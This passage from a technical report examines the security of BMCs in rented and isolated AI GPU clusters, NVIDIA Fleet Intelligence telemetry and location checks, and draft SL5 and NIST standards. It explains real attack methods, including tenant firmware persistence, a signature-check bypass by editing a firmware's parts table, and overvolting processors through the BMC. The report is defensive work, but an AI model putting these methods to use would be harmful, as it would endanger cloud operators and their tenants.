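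| Turn off the in-band command channel and block its drivers on the host | An intruder on the host adding BMC accounts or changing BMC firmware | Some setup steps use the channel |
| Give every BMC its own username and password | One stolen password opening many BMCs | NVIDIA's software stores one login for a whole category of trays |
| Give every BMC its own VLAN | One BMC attacking its neighbours | Ordinary VLANs run out at 4,094 |
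| Use a dedicated management port | The BMC appearing on the host's network by accident | The board's designer decides whether there is one |

Turning off IPMI would remove the largest group of flaws, but Moore also lists five in Redfish and the BMCs' web pages, one of which can be exploited without logging in. In the internet scan, Redfish answered on more than twice as many devices as IPMI did, so limiting who can connect to Redfish is as important as turning off IPMI. Turning off SSH where nobody uses it would also be sensible, since the iLO 4 memory error was in SSH.

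Simply giving each BMC its own VLAN is not practical for a cluster with nearly 99,000 BMCs. Operators could get the same protection by setting the switches to block traffic between BMCs, as Babkin recommends.

The six controls do not include patching, but runZero's notice recommends a formal patching process, along with a VPN or dedicated network and closer monitoring for any BMC that operators cannot fully isolate. In August, the controls were the only help available for most of the flaws, and several would also protect against undiscovered flaws.

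Turning off the in-band command channel is the control operators are most likely to skip, because it protects against an intruder who already has administrator rights on the host. Few people should have those rights in a company's own cluster, but companies that rent out whole servers give them to every customer, and Moore notes that these companies do turn the channel off.

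## Rented bare-metal servers: firmware changes that outlast the tenant

In an ordinary cloud, a customer rents a virtual machine, and the provider's software runs between it and the hardware. A bare-metal customer rents the physical server with nothing in between and has administrator rights on it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the leading AI labs rent bare-metal GPU clusters from neoclouds, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The labs usually give the neocloud's staff only read-only access.

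When a rental ends, the provider rents the server to someone else. Erasing the disks removes the old customer's files but does not change the BMC's firmware. A customer who had altered that firmware could therefore spy on the next customer or damage the server, after paying for only a short rental.

### Reaching the BMC from the host

The simplest route is the in-band command channel. Eclypsium explains that it needs no BMC password because IPMI checks passwords only when a caller opens a session, and this channel has no sessions. If the host sends the BMC new firmware, the only remaining barrier is the BMC's signature check, which some BMCs don't perform.

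HPE servers have their own second channel. On iLO 4, a program with administrator rights on the host can use it to get full control of the BMC without logging in, and HPE ships this as a feature, according to Moore. Moore's team also used administrator rights on the host to read the BMC's factory password. A customer could save that password and try it after returning the server, which might work if the provider resets the BMC to factory settings between customers.

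Customers with virtual machines would have to break out of them before they could attack the BMC. Eclypsium points out that an attacker who managed this could use the BMC against every customer on the same physical server.

### The ASPEED bridges and Cloudflare's response

The ASPEED memory bridges let the host bypass even the signature check. They give it access to the controller for the flash chip that stores the BMC's firmware, so a tenant could rewrite the firmware without using the BMC's update program. Smith, Jeffery and Stanley disclosed this flaw in *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) and nicknamed it "pantsdown".

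The attack opens no BMC session, so it probably wouldn't appear in login records. One of the bridges is a debugging port, which an attacker could also reach over a network in the unusual case that someone had connected the BMC's console to a device that shares serial ports.

Cloudflare, an internet services company, had this problem in its own fleet. *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, by Chamorro and Weekly, describes how a vendor warned the company of critical flaws in the BMC software on the QuantaGrid D52B, a server made by Quanta. Some of the firmware versions Cloudflare ran were vulnerable, so it tested Quanta's patch and installed it on the affected BMCs.

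Cloudflare also described its other protections:

- Staff can reach the management networks only from within each data centre, through jump hosts that check their identity.
- Only some programs on the host can contact the BMC.
- Cloudflare disables the BMCs' default accounts and changes the remaining passwords regularly.
- The BMCs log logins, configuration changes and firmware updates.

Cloudflare found no malicious activity. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attacker using the bridges would not have needed to log in.

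A company that rents out servers could copy most of these measures, but it can't limit which programs on the host contact the BMC, because the tenant decides what runs there. It has to block access on the BMC's side instead, with firmware that disables the bridges and the command channel.

### Cloudborne: one changed bit on IBM's cloud

Eclypsium tested whether a change to BMC firmware would remain after a rented server was returned. It chose SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM had bought in 2013 and merged into IBM Cloud, because the logistics were simple and the hardware was easy to get. It then noticed that SoftLayer used Supermicro servers, which Eclypsium's earlier research had shown to be vulnerable. IBM's bare-metal service also gave customers access to the BMC.

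The researchers picked a data centre that seemed to have few servers of one type, so they would have a good chance of getting the same machine twice. They rented a server, which took about 45 minutes to set up, confirmed that its BMC had the newest firmware available, and recorded the chassis serial number. They then installed a copy of the BMC firmware with one bit changed in a text file comment, where it would have no effect. They also added a BMC account with administrator rights.

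Next, they returned the server to IBM and rented more servers from a different account until they got the same chassis back. The table shows what they found on it.

| What the researchers checked | After IBM had taken back the server and rented it out again |
|---|---|
| The changed bit in the BMC firmware | Still there |
| The extra administrator account | Gone |
| The BMC's logs | Still there |
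| The BMC's root password | The same as before |

IBM had evidently cleaned up the BMC's accounts but not reinstalled its firmware. A new customer could learn from the old logs what the previous one had been doing, and a former customer who knew the root password could more easily get back in. The researchers needed no hacking skills to change the firmware, so any customer could have done the same.

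The test covered only one server, and the researchers did not install malicious firmware or attack another customer. An attacker can't choose who rents the server next, so attacking a particular company would take luck or a provider with few customers for that type of server.

Eclypsium and IBM disagreed about how serious this was. Eclypsium first wrote to IBM on 6 September 2018, and IBM published a notice on 25 February 2019. SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reported that IBM rated the problem low severity. IBM argued that a BMC's limited processing power and memory make such attacks difficult, according to the copy of its notice in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019). Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10 and replied that a BMC has more control over the server than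 the host does, however slow its processor is. Eclypsium has the better argument, because an attacker can take over a host through the BMC's remote console, which needs very little computing power.

IBM nevertheless made a substantial fix. It began reinstalling the factory firmware on every BMC before renting the server to another customer. It also erased the logs and created new passwords, according to Data Center Knowledge. Each customer's BMCs were on a private network, which would stop one customer's BMC from directly attacking another's. Eclypsium had still seen no sign of these changes on 16 February, nine days before IBM's notice.

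### iLOBleed: malware that faked its own removal

Reinstalling the firmware helps only if the BMC actually installs the new copy. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware it named iLOBleed, which prevented this on HPE's iLO 4. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) reported that Amnpardaz had been investigating iLOBleed attacks on Iranian organisations since 2020.

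iLOBleed was disguised as a module of the BMC's firmware. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the malware blocked the update and pretended that it had worked, as Security Affairs reported. It showed the new version number on the BMC's web page and elsewhere. The disguise had one weakness, which was that HPE had changed the look of the web page considerably between versions, so an observant administrator could notice that the page still looked old.

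The attackers set iLOBleed to wipe the servers' disks at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the operating system would lose everything again. Amnpardaz thought the malware was expensive to develop and that using it to destroy data was a mistake, because the destruction drew attention to it.

It is unclear how iLOBleed got onto the BMCs. The attackers may have exploited an old flaw over the network, or taken over a host first and then reached its BMC. HPE (2022), in a support reply that a customer posted on its forum, linked the malware to an iLO 4 flaw that it had patched in 2017. The patch would close that route to a clean BMC, but on an infected one the update would appear to succeed without being installed.

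HPE told the customer that iLO 5 was not affected. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reports that the malware affected servers without a hardware root of trust, and that newer iLO 5 servers could also be at risk if an attacker could install older firmware on them. None of these accounts mentions a rented server, but they show that a provider can't rely on the BMC's own report that a reinstall worked, and must instead write to the BMC's flash chip directly or have a separate chip check the firmware.

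### How Supermicro's signature check failed

A signature check should stop a tenant from installing altered firmware. The server maker computes a hash of the firmware, which is a kind of checksum, and signs it with a private key that only the maker has. When someone uploads new firmware, the BMC hashes the file and uses the matching public key to check that the maker signed the same hash. If anyone has altered the file, the hashes differ and the BMC rejects the update.

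Supermicro's check used strong cryptography, but the uploaded file determined which parts the BMC checked. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust*, written for the security company Binarly, that each firmware file contains a table listing its parts, such as the bootloader (the program that starts first) and the kernel (the core of the BMC's operating system). The BMC hashed the parts listed in the table. An attacker could move the genuine parts to unused space in the file, put malicious code in their old places, and edit the table to list the new locations. The BMC would then hash the genuine code, accept the signature, and run the malicious code.

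NVIDIA's offensive security team found this flaw first. Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes.

| Disclosed | Flaw | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | The BMC trusted whatever locations the table gave |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | The fix checked the locations, but an attacker could make the BMC read a different table |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | Some newer boards had the original mistake in a separate version of the check |
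| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | The next fix checked where the table was, but dropped the earlier checks on its contents |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | On the newer boards, the fix did not make sure that the signature covered the whole table |

In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) concluded that the January 2026 updates fixed the problem. The updates also stop attackers from reinstalling a vulnerable version, because Supermicro moved parts of the firmware and the new check rejects the old layout. However, Ivanov noted two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro still used the same signing keys. On the newer boards, it had also put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected area that held the old ones, so an attacker with full control of that system could bypass them.

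The flaws also bypassed a hardware root of trust, a protection meant to work even when the update check fails. Supermicro advertises this feature on the X13SEM-F, but the board's hardware checked only the bootloader at startup, so Ivanov's altered kernel ran even with the feature on.

An attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC to exploit these flaws, which a tenant could get by adding an account through the in-band command channel. If the provider later deleted the account, as IBM did in Eclypsium's test, the altered firmware would remain. An attacker could also trick the provider's staff into installing the altered file, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

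Supermicro lists more than 100 products affected by the January 2026 flaws, including the H13DSG-OM, its board for AMD's MI300X accelerators. The company knew of no malicious use of them. Some boards need an intermediate firmware version before they can install the fix, which slows updates across a large fleet.

Other vendors have made different mistakes. Moore found that one vendor's BMCs protected firmware only with a checksum, which anyone can recompute after changing the file. Another vendor's BMCs read the public key from a file that users could replace, so an attacker could sign modified firmware and supply the matching key.

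### Two flaws reported in summer 2026

In June 2026, Supermicro published another flaw, reported by Hoang Bui and the red team at CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters. A red team attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses. The BMC did not properly check its email alert settings, so someone with administrator rights could hide commands in them that the BMC would run.

An administrator could use CVE-2026-3820 to run any program on the BMC, and Supermicro warns that the flaw could compromise the BMC permanently. Supermicro lists 23 affected boards and a fixed version for each, but the list is mislabeled with the number of another flaw, CVE-2025-12006. An operator who searched by number could confuse the two sets of fixes. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3820* gives the correct number.

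The other flaw was in Ironic, the part of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack that providers use to install and manage physical machines. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) reports that a user with permission to deploy a server through Ironic could add a step that sent raw IPMI commands to that server's BMC. OpenStack had meant to let only system administrators send these commands, but users could also send them through the deployment, cleaning and servicing steps.

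In this case, the provider's own software sends the commands, so turning off the channel between the host and the BMC would not help. The flaw, CVE-2026-54423, affects Ironic from version 22.1.0 onwards. OpenStack fixed it in versions 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1 by blocking raw IPMI commands in certain steps, and warned that this could break procedures in clouds that rely on those commands. A provider that doesn't let customers use Ironic directly is probably much less exposed.

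Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues warned in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) that customers of OpenStack's bare-metal service have to trust all of OpenStack, which can run to millions of lines of code.

### PMFault: destroying a processor through its power supply

A tenant who controls the BMC could also break the server. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed this on a Supermicro X11SSL-CF, an 11th-generation board. The attack started with administrator rights on the host and required neither a BMC password nor physical access.

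In the experiment that Eclypsium cites, Chen and Oswald took over the BMC from the host, using the command channel and weaknesses in the firmware's signing. On the board they tested, the BMC connects to the voltage regulator, the chip that sets how much voltage the processor gets. They set the regulator far above the processor's limit, which destroyed Intel Xeon processors.

Chen and Oswald also lowered the voltage, which made the processor produce wrong results. The errors affected even SGX, an Intel feature that protects a program from the rest of the machine. Intel had fixed an earlier attack of this kind by disabling the processor's own voltage control, but the BMC reaches the regulator by a different route. SGX's attestation does not cover the BMC's firmware, so a remote checker would see nothing wrong.

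Chen and Oswald reported the flaw (CVE-2022-43309) to Supermicro and Intel in April 2022. Supermicro began looking into fixes for the 11th generation and said the attack does not work on the 12th, where the BMC accepts only signed firmware and filters commands to the regulator. Binarly later bypassed the signature check on 12th-generation boards, so until January 2026 the protection may have depended on the filter alone. The X11SSL-CF has jumpers (small switches on the board) that disconnect the regulator, but the manual doesn't mention them. On some other boards, the regulator is always connected.

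The experiment damaged a CPU. It is unclear whether a BMC could do the same to a GPU, because GPU boards have their own controllers and probably different power circuits. A dead CPU would still put the server's GPUs out of use until a technician replaced the CPU.

An air gap makes it much harder to steal a model's weights, because the thief has to get them out of the isolated network, but it offers little protection against this kind of sabotage once someone has administrator rights on the hosts.

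### What providers can do between tenants

Each of the main defences covers part of the problem.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the host's command channel | Tenants adding BMC accounts or sending firmware from the host | The ASPEED bridges and HPE's own channel, which need separate settings |
| Reinstall BMC firmware between tenants | Most firmware changes, including Eclypsium's changed bit | Malware that fakes the update; firmware on other parts |
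| Hardware root of trust | Altered firmware running at startup | Any firmware that the hardware doesn't check, such as the kernel on Supermicro's X13SEM-F |
| Attestation | Firmware changes going unnoticed | Parts that can't report their firmware |

Reinstalling firmware takes the server out of service, and many parts besides the BMC have firmware. Eclypsium warns that attackers could also hide malicious code in drives and network cards, so a provider that reinstalls only the BMC firmware could leave that code in place.

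Customers cannot see the provider reinstall a server's firmware, so they have to trust that it happened. Bolted, a system built by Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, uses attestation to let customers check the server themselves. It first puts a newly rented server in an "airlock", a network separate from the customer's other machines. A security chip called a TPM signs hashes of the firmware and software that ran at startup, and the customer's own program compares them with a list of approved ones. Servers that pass join the customer's network, and the rest go back to the provider.

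In the prototype, renting and setting up a server took about three minutes, and attestation added about 25% to the set-up time. The added time is short compared with most training runs. Attestation also identifies the exact firmware version, so it would reject an old version with a known flaw. A signature check would accept that version because it only confirms that the maker signed the file.

Bolted's main limitation in 2019 was that GPUs and network cards had no standard way to report their firmware to an outside checker. NVIDIA now offers attestation for GPUs. The BMC can also be a gap, because a TPM usually records only what ran on the host. Supermicro lists a separate TPM for the BMC on only some models.

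### Which defences GPU clouds use

There is little public evidence on this, and most of it comes from companies describing their own practices. Moore does not name the bare-metal providers that turn off the host's command channel, or say how many do.

Lambda, a GPU cloud, keeps control of the BMCs on its bare-metal servers and uses them to monitor the hardware and manage startup. Each server also has a BlueField card, which sets up the server's network identity and storage. Lambda configures the card so that the tenant can't reach it from the host, which removes another place where a tenant could leave altered firmware. Tenants can use the server's TPM to run their own attestation.

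*Case Study*, an Eclypsium webinar by Dobry and Snyder, discusses an unnamed GPU cloud that uses Eclypsium's products. One of its topics is checking servers between customers. CoreWeave's red team evidently looks for BMC flaws. In 2019, IBM published how it reinstalls BMC firmware between tenants, but I know of no GPU cloud that has done the same.

In independent tests between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters from 25 providers. At some providers, they could see information about other customers because the BMC network was open between tenants. They do not say how many providers had this problem. After the team reported the flaws, the providers fixed them or confirmed that fixes were on the way.

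In *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, a DEF CON 33 talk, Demirkapi also described bare-metal clouds for machine learning that were vulnerable to decades-old attacks. According to Thinkst's listing of the talk, the attacks included hijacking the process that sets up a new server. This could let an attacker take over a server before its customer had installed anything, even if the provider had just reinstalled all the firmware.

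## NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence: health data sent to the vendor's cloud

NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence collects measurements from GPU servers, analyses them in NVIDIA's cloud and shows the operator the results on a web page. It needs a connection from the servers to NVIDIA, whereas Mission Control can run without internet access. The GPU cloud Lambda was an early customer of Fleet Intelligence.

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as opt-in software that customers would install themselves. It became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, so that they can verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export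 control agency. By then, the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

### One error, from the GPU to the dashboard

Fleet Intelligence consists of an agent, which is a small program on each host, and a cloud service that analyses what the agents send. One of the four GPUs in a compute tray can stop responding to the host, which engineers call "falling off the bus".

1. The GPU driver notices the fault and writes an XID error to the kernel log, the operating system's record of low-level events.
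2. The agent picks up the error. It also takes regular readings from DCGM, which gets them through the driver, as NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains.
3. The agent marks the GPU as unhealthy and makes this result available to monitoring programs inside the site.
4. If the operator has enrolled the machine in the service, the agent also sends the result to NVIDIA over an encrypted web connection.
5. The service groups related XID errors into a "burst". It gives the burst a category, such as "Off the Bus", and shows whether the errors disrupted a job and what to do about them.
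6. The operator sees an alert on the dashboard. She can also receive alerts by email, Slack or webhook (an automatic message to another program).

She then has to make the repair herself. If the service recommends a reset and the host no longer responds, she will need the BMC.

The agent runs on the host, so a fault can also stop the agent. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* list a bug, now fixed, in which a hung GPU driver stopped the agent from sending data. If the whole host crashes, the service can only show that the agent has gone offline.

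The release notes also mention a separate out-of-band collector, which reads the health of firmware components on the GPU board. A machine that runs this collector probably needs connections to both the BMCs and the internet, which would make it a possible path between the management network and the outside. An operator should therefore examine it more carefully than the agent on the host.

### What the agent sends

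NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data that the agent collects and gives a reason for each item. The table groups the main ones.

| Kind of data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity | Hostname, machine identifier, serial numbers of GPUs and disks |
| Network | Public and private IP addresses, hardware addresses of network interfaces |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, GPU driver and GPU firmware |
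| Storage | Disk models, sizes and space used |
| Health | Temperatures, memory errors, XID errors, faults on the NVLink connections |
| Activity | Power use, GPU memory in use, how busy each type of processing unit is, traffic between GPUs |

NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would exclude model weights, training data and prompts. However, a bug fix in the release notes suggests that the service also receives the raw text of XID messages from the kernel log, which can include the name of the program using the GPU.

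The service keeps an operator's data for 365 days by default, a period the operator can change, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. NVIDIA also collects "anonymous signals and other metadata" about faults from all its customers, for models that later releases will use to sort and predict failures. The announcement doesn't explain how NVIDIA makes the signals anonymous or whether an operator's retention setting applies to them.

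Operators can check much of this themselves. NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code under the Apache licence, with build instructions. The agent can also write its measurements to a file on the host, so operators can read a sample before connecting anything.

She probably can't read all the code that takes the measurements, because the agent depends on a DCGM package that NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* lists with "proprietary" in its name. She also can't learn from the agent's source code what NVIDIA does with the data after receiving it.

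### How the attestation check works

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to check whether someone has altered a GPU's firmware, because temperature and error readings don't show this. It runs attestation daily or when the operator asks for it.

The agent first requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a key that NVIDIA has certified, so a fake GPU could not produce a valid signature. The agent sends the signed report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS compares the measurements with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of expected values that NVIDIA creates when it builds the GPU's firmware. It then returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.

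When an operator enrols a machine, the agent also stores an address for fetching nonces, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. A nonce is a random number used only once. If the GPU includes it in the signed report, as is normal in attestation, an attacker can't pass the check by resending an old report.

Fleet Intelligence offers this check only for NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so an operator with H100s gets health data from the service but no attestation. The check also doesn't cover the BMC, so every GPU in a server could pass even if a tenant had altered the BMC's firmware, as Eclypsium did on IBM's cloud.

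### Can the check run offline?

The comparison itself can run on a local machine. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can use a local verifier instead of NRAS. But the verifier still gets its reference files from NRAS, so an isolated site could not use it in that form.

An isolated site would need a verifier that reads the files from local storage. This should be possible, because each file covers one firmware version, whose expected values don't change. Someone could download the files on an outside machine and carry them in with the firmware.

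The reference files therefore need to match the firmware on the GPUs, but they don't need to be recent. If a site updated its firmware without bringing in the new reference files, healthy GPUs would fail the check.

An isolated site's information about revoked certificates goes out of date. If NVIDIA learned that someone had stolen a signing key, it could revoke the key's certificate, but the site would keep accepting that certificate until someone brought in updated information. It is unclear how old this information can be before NVIDIA's tools refuse it. A sensible site would update it at least as often as it updates its firmware, and sooner if NVIDIA announced a problem.

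Alternatively, the site could collect signed reports on the hosts and carry them to a connected machine to submit to NRAS. The site would not need local reference files, but the reports would identify its GPUs to NVIDIA, and each check would require carrying reports out and results back.

### Can the agent change a server?

NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and says it will not modify the host's configuration. In the December announcement, NVIDIA also said that the software can't change how GPUs operate, and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

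The open source code makes it easier to believe that NVIDIA wrote the agent to be read-only, but the operating system doesn't necessarily enforce that limit. NVIDIA's instructions start the agent with administrator rights. An attacker who slipped malicious code into an update, or found a serious flaw in the agent, could use those rights to change the host and might also get into the BMC through the in-band command channel. Operators can reduce this risk by building the agent from source they have reviewed, testing each new version on a few machines, and turning off the command channel.

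The agent is read-only, but the service's alerts could also lead to changes on a server. If an operator connected its webhooks to software that automatically takes faulty machines out of use, false alerts could shut down healthy ones, as false telemetry could in Mission Control.

### Can someone abuse the outbound connection?

The agent opens the connection to NVIDIA, so the operator doesn't have to accept incoming connections from the internet. According to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting*, the hosts need to reach an NVIDIA address over HTTPS. A firewall can block everything else. This is much safer than a BMC on the public internet, but three risks remain.

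An intruder on a host could use the permitted route to send out stolen data, for instance by enrolling the machine in their own NVIDIA account. A firewall that checks only the destination would let this through. Even a slow link is enough to send a password or a small file.

The agents also receive data over the connection. If attackers took control of NVIDIA's service, they could send the agents malformed replies, and a bug in the agent might give the attackers access to many customers' hosts at once.

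The third risk is theft of the operator's account. Since version 1.6, customers have been able to retrieve all their data through an API with a secret key. The service also checks each machine against NVIDIA's database of known vulnerabilities. Someone who stole a key with enough access could therefore get a list of the operator's servers, with their internal addresses, software versions and unpatched flaws, without entering the cluster.

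According to NVIDIA's configuration guide, an operator can send the agents' traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards web requests. The hosts then don't need direct internet access. If the proxy can decrypt the traffic, it can also reject messages that have an unusual format or use someone else's account.

A data diode, which physically lets data pass in only one direction, would not work with the agent's normal mode because HTTPS needs replies. In offline mode, the agent writes its data to CSV or JSON files, which could pass through a diode. However, the user guide does not describe how to upload such files to the service, so the operator would have to analyse them with other tools.

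### What the data reveals about training

Fleet Intelligence data can reveal a lot about how a company trains a model, even without access to the model. The number of GPUs that become busy at the same time shows roughly how large a training run is. Traffic between GPUs shows which ones work together, and regular dips in activity may show when the run saves checkpoints. XID errors show when hardware failed and perhaps how much time the company lost.

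Someone with this data could also estimate a run's total computation, which AI companies often keep secret. The agent records the percentage of time that each GPU's tensor cores are active, and these cores do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each GPU in a GB200 cluster can do about 2.5 × 10^15 half-precision operations a second. If a run used 9,216 of these GPUs for 90 days, with the tensor cores active 40% of the time, it would have used about 7 × 10^25 operations. The estimate would be rough, but probably good enough for a competitor or a foreign government to judge the size of the project.

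The agent also records which kind of arithmetic the GPUs are doing. NVIDIA's list links integer tensor operations to running models compressed to save memory, so a fleet that uses these operations heavily is probably serving users rather than training a new model.

An operator can leave out some of these measurements and events, and can change how often the agent takes readings. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations turns off DCGM's profiling data, which includes the tensor core readings. Power and memory use would still show when a large run started and stopped, so hiding the activity completely would mean turning off most of what makes the service useful.

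In rented clusters, the provider and the tenant can both use the service. Since version 1.3, cloud providers have been able to set up their own notifications about tenants' machines, and version 1.8 added a page where they can view XID bursts. A lab that gives its provider only limited access to its hosts should ask what the provider can see through Fleet Intelligence.

### Location checks

The press quickly noticed that the service could track GPUs' locations, which NVIDIA's December 2025 announcement did not advertise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the service could deter smuggling, but smugglers would not opt in. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the service could indicate which country a chip was in.

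The agent already collects a server's public IP address and the name of its "compute zone", which hint at its location but are easy to fake. A VPN can change the IP address, and the operator can set the zone name when enrolling the machine. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the service also uses communications latency, the time messages take to travel.

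Latency is harder to fake because signals can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal can go about 100 km and back in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a GPU a nonce and gets a signed reply in 5 milliseconds, the GPU must be within about 500 km. A smuggler can make the GPU seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless another device near the server can sign for it.

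*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the accuracy of these methods at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify most countries, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A GPU's location also doesn't show who is using it, so these methods would not catch a Chinese company that rents GPUs remotely in Malaysia. Voltgrid News also reported that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest older GPUs such as the H100, so its evidence of their location is probably easier to fake.

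### Could the connection become compulsory?

US law did not require these location checks as of 30 November 2026, when Voltgrid News reported that lawmakers were still weighing the Chip Security Act. The bill, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced AI chips. The Senate was considering adding it and two other chip security bills to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

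In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reported that nothing was in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA decided to use Fleet Intelligence for location audits, which makes Foster's account more believable.

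NVIDIA's own requirement could affect operators sooner than a law. It applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, and NVIDIA has not said when it starts, which GPUs it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

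Since November 2026, US rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which adds to the pressure to use Fleet Intelligence. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the service if that helped its customers get approval. Many companies could therefore end up using Fleet Intelligence even though no law requires them to.

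A location rule based on latency would be very difficult for an air-gapped cluster, because measuring a signal's travel time requires a live connection, at least during the check, and files carried in on a disk can't replace it. In principle, an operator could limit the connection to a relay that lets only a nonce in and only a signed reply out. The relay's delay would make the GPU seem slightly further away than it is, which may not matter if the check only has to establish the country.

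Physical inspection would avoid the connection. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites to check that its products are still where they should be. Inspectors can't visit often, and they bring their own security risks, but a regulator could accept visits instead of a connection for sites that have a good reason to stay isolated.

### What an operator loses by declining

An operator who is free to decline can replace most of the service with tools inside the cluster.

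| What the service provides | Local replacement | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Health readings and charts | DCGM or the agent's local output, with Prometheus and Grafana | A ready-made view of several sites |
| Explanations of XID errors | A copy of NVIDIA's published list of XID codes | Automatic grouping into bursts, with recommended actions |
| Alerts | Alert rules in the local monitoring software | Little, once someone has written the rules |
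| Checks for known vulnerabilities | NVIDIA's security notices, which staff bring in and compare with installed versions | Automatic matching |
| GPU attestation | A local verifier with reference files that staff bring in | Up-to-date revocation information |
| Inventory report signed by NVIDIA | None | Evidence that an outside auditor might accept |
| Failure prediction, in future releases | The site's own fault records | Patterns from other customers' GPUs |

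The operator can still use the agent without enrolling it. The agent can scan a machine for faults and supply its readings to Prometheus, so the site gets the same basic measurements without sending them to NVIDIA. Some of NVIDIA's other management software also works without the company's cloud. For example, the *Release Notes* for NICo, NVIDIA's infrastructure controller, describe a "disconnected" version.

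Small operators would probably lose the most, because they see too few failures to learn much from their own records. NVIDIA built the service partly on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A company with 100,000 GPUs has plenty of failures and can probably afford staff to study them.

An operator can stop a machine from sending new data by unenrolling it, which deletes the machine's credentials and NVIDIA's addresses from the agent. Unenrolling doesn't bring back data the agent has already sent.

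## What the SL5 Standard and the NIST draft ask of an isolated AI cluster

Operators currently choose whether to keep a cluster off outside networks, but two drafts from 2026 could eventually make isolation an expectation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would forbid any connection between a cluster and outside networks. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, mentions air-gapping only as something that data centres sometimes need. Both drafts are voluntary. The NIST draft describes BMCs as a threat but offers no specific remedy, and the SL5 draft never mentions them.

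### Security Level 5

"SL5" is the highest of five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation. The report covers how to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the team identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. The list includes ways of getting into air-gapped networks, so the team did not treat an air gap as complete protection.

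SL1 protects against amateurs, SL2 against professionals looking for an easy target, and SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 and SL5 deal with attacks by states. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart described SL5 as the level for an organisation that is a state's priority target.

Thiergart and colleagues describe that attacker as about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. runZero found 123 flaws in BMCs and similar devices in about a month, working mostly from firmware that anyone can download. An operator who takes SL5 seriously should therefore assume that the attacker already knows of unpublished BMC flaws.

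The draft SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, which brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the institute runs the group to give US AI companies the option of reaching SL5, which current best practice does not achieve. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

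### One isolated network inside another

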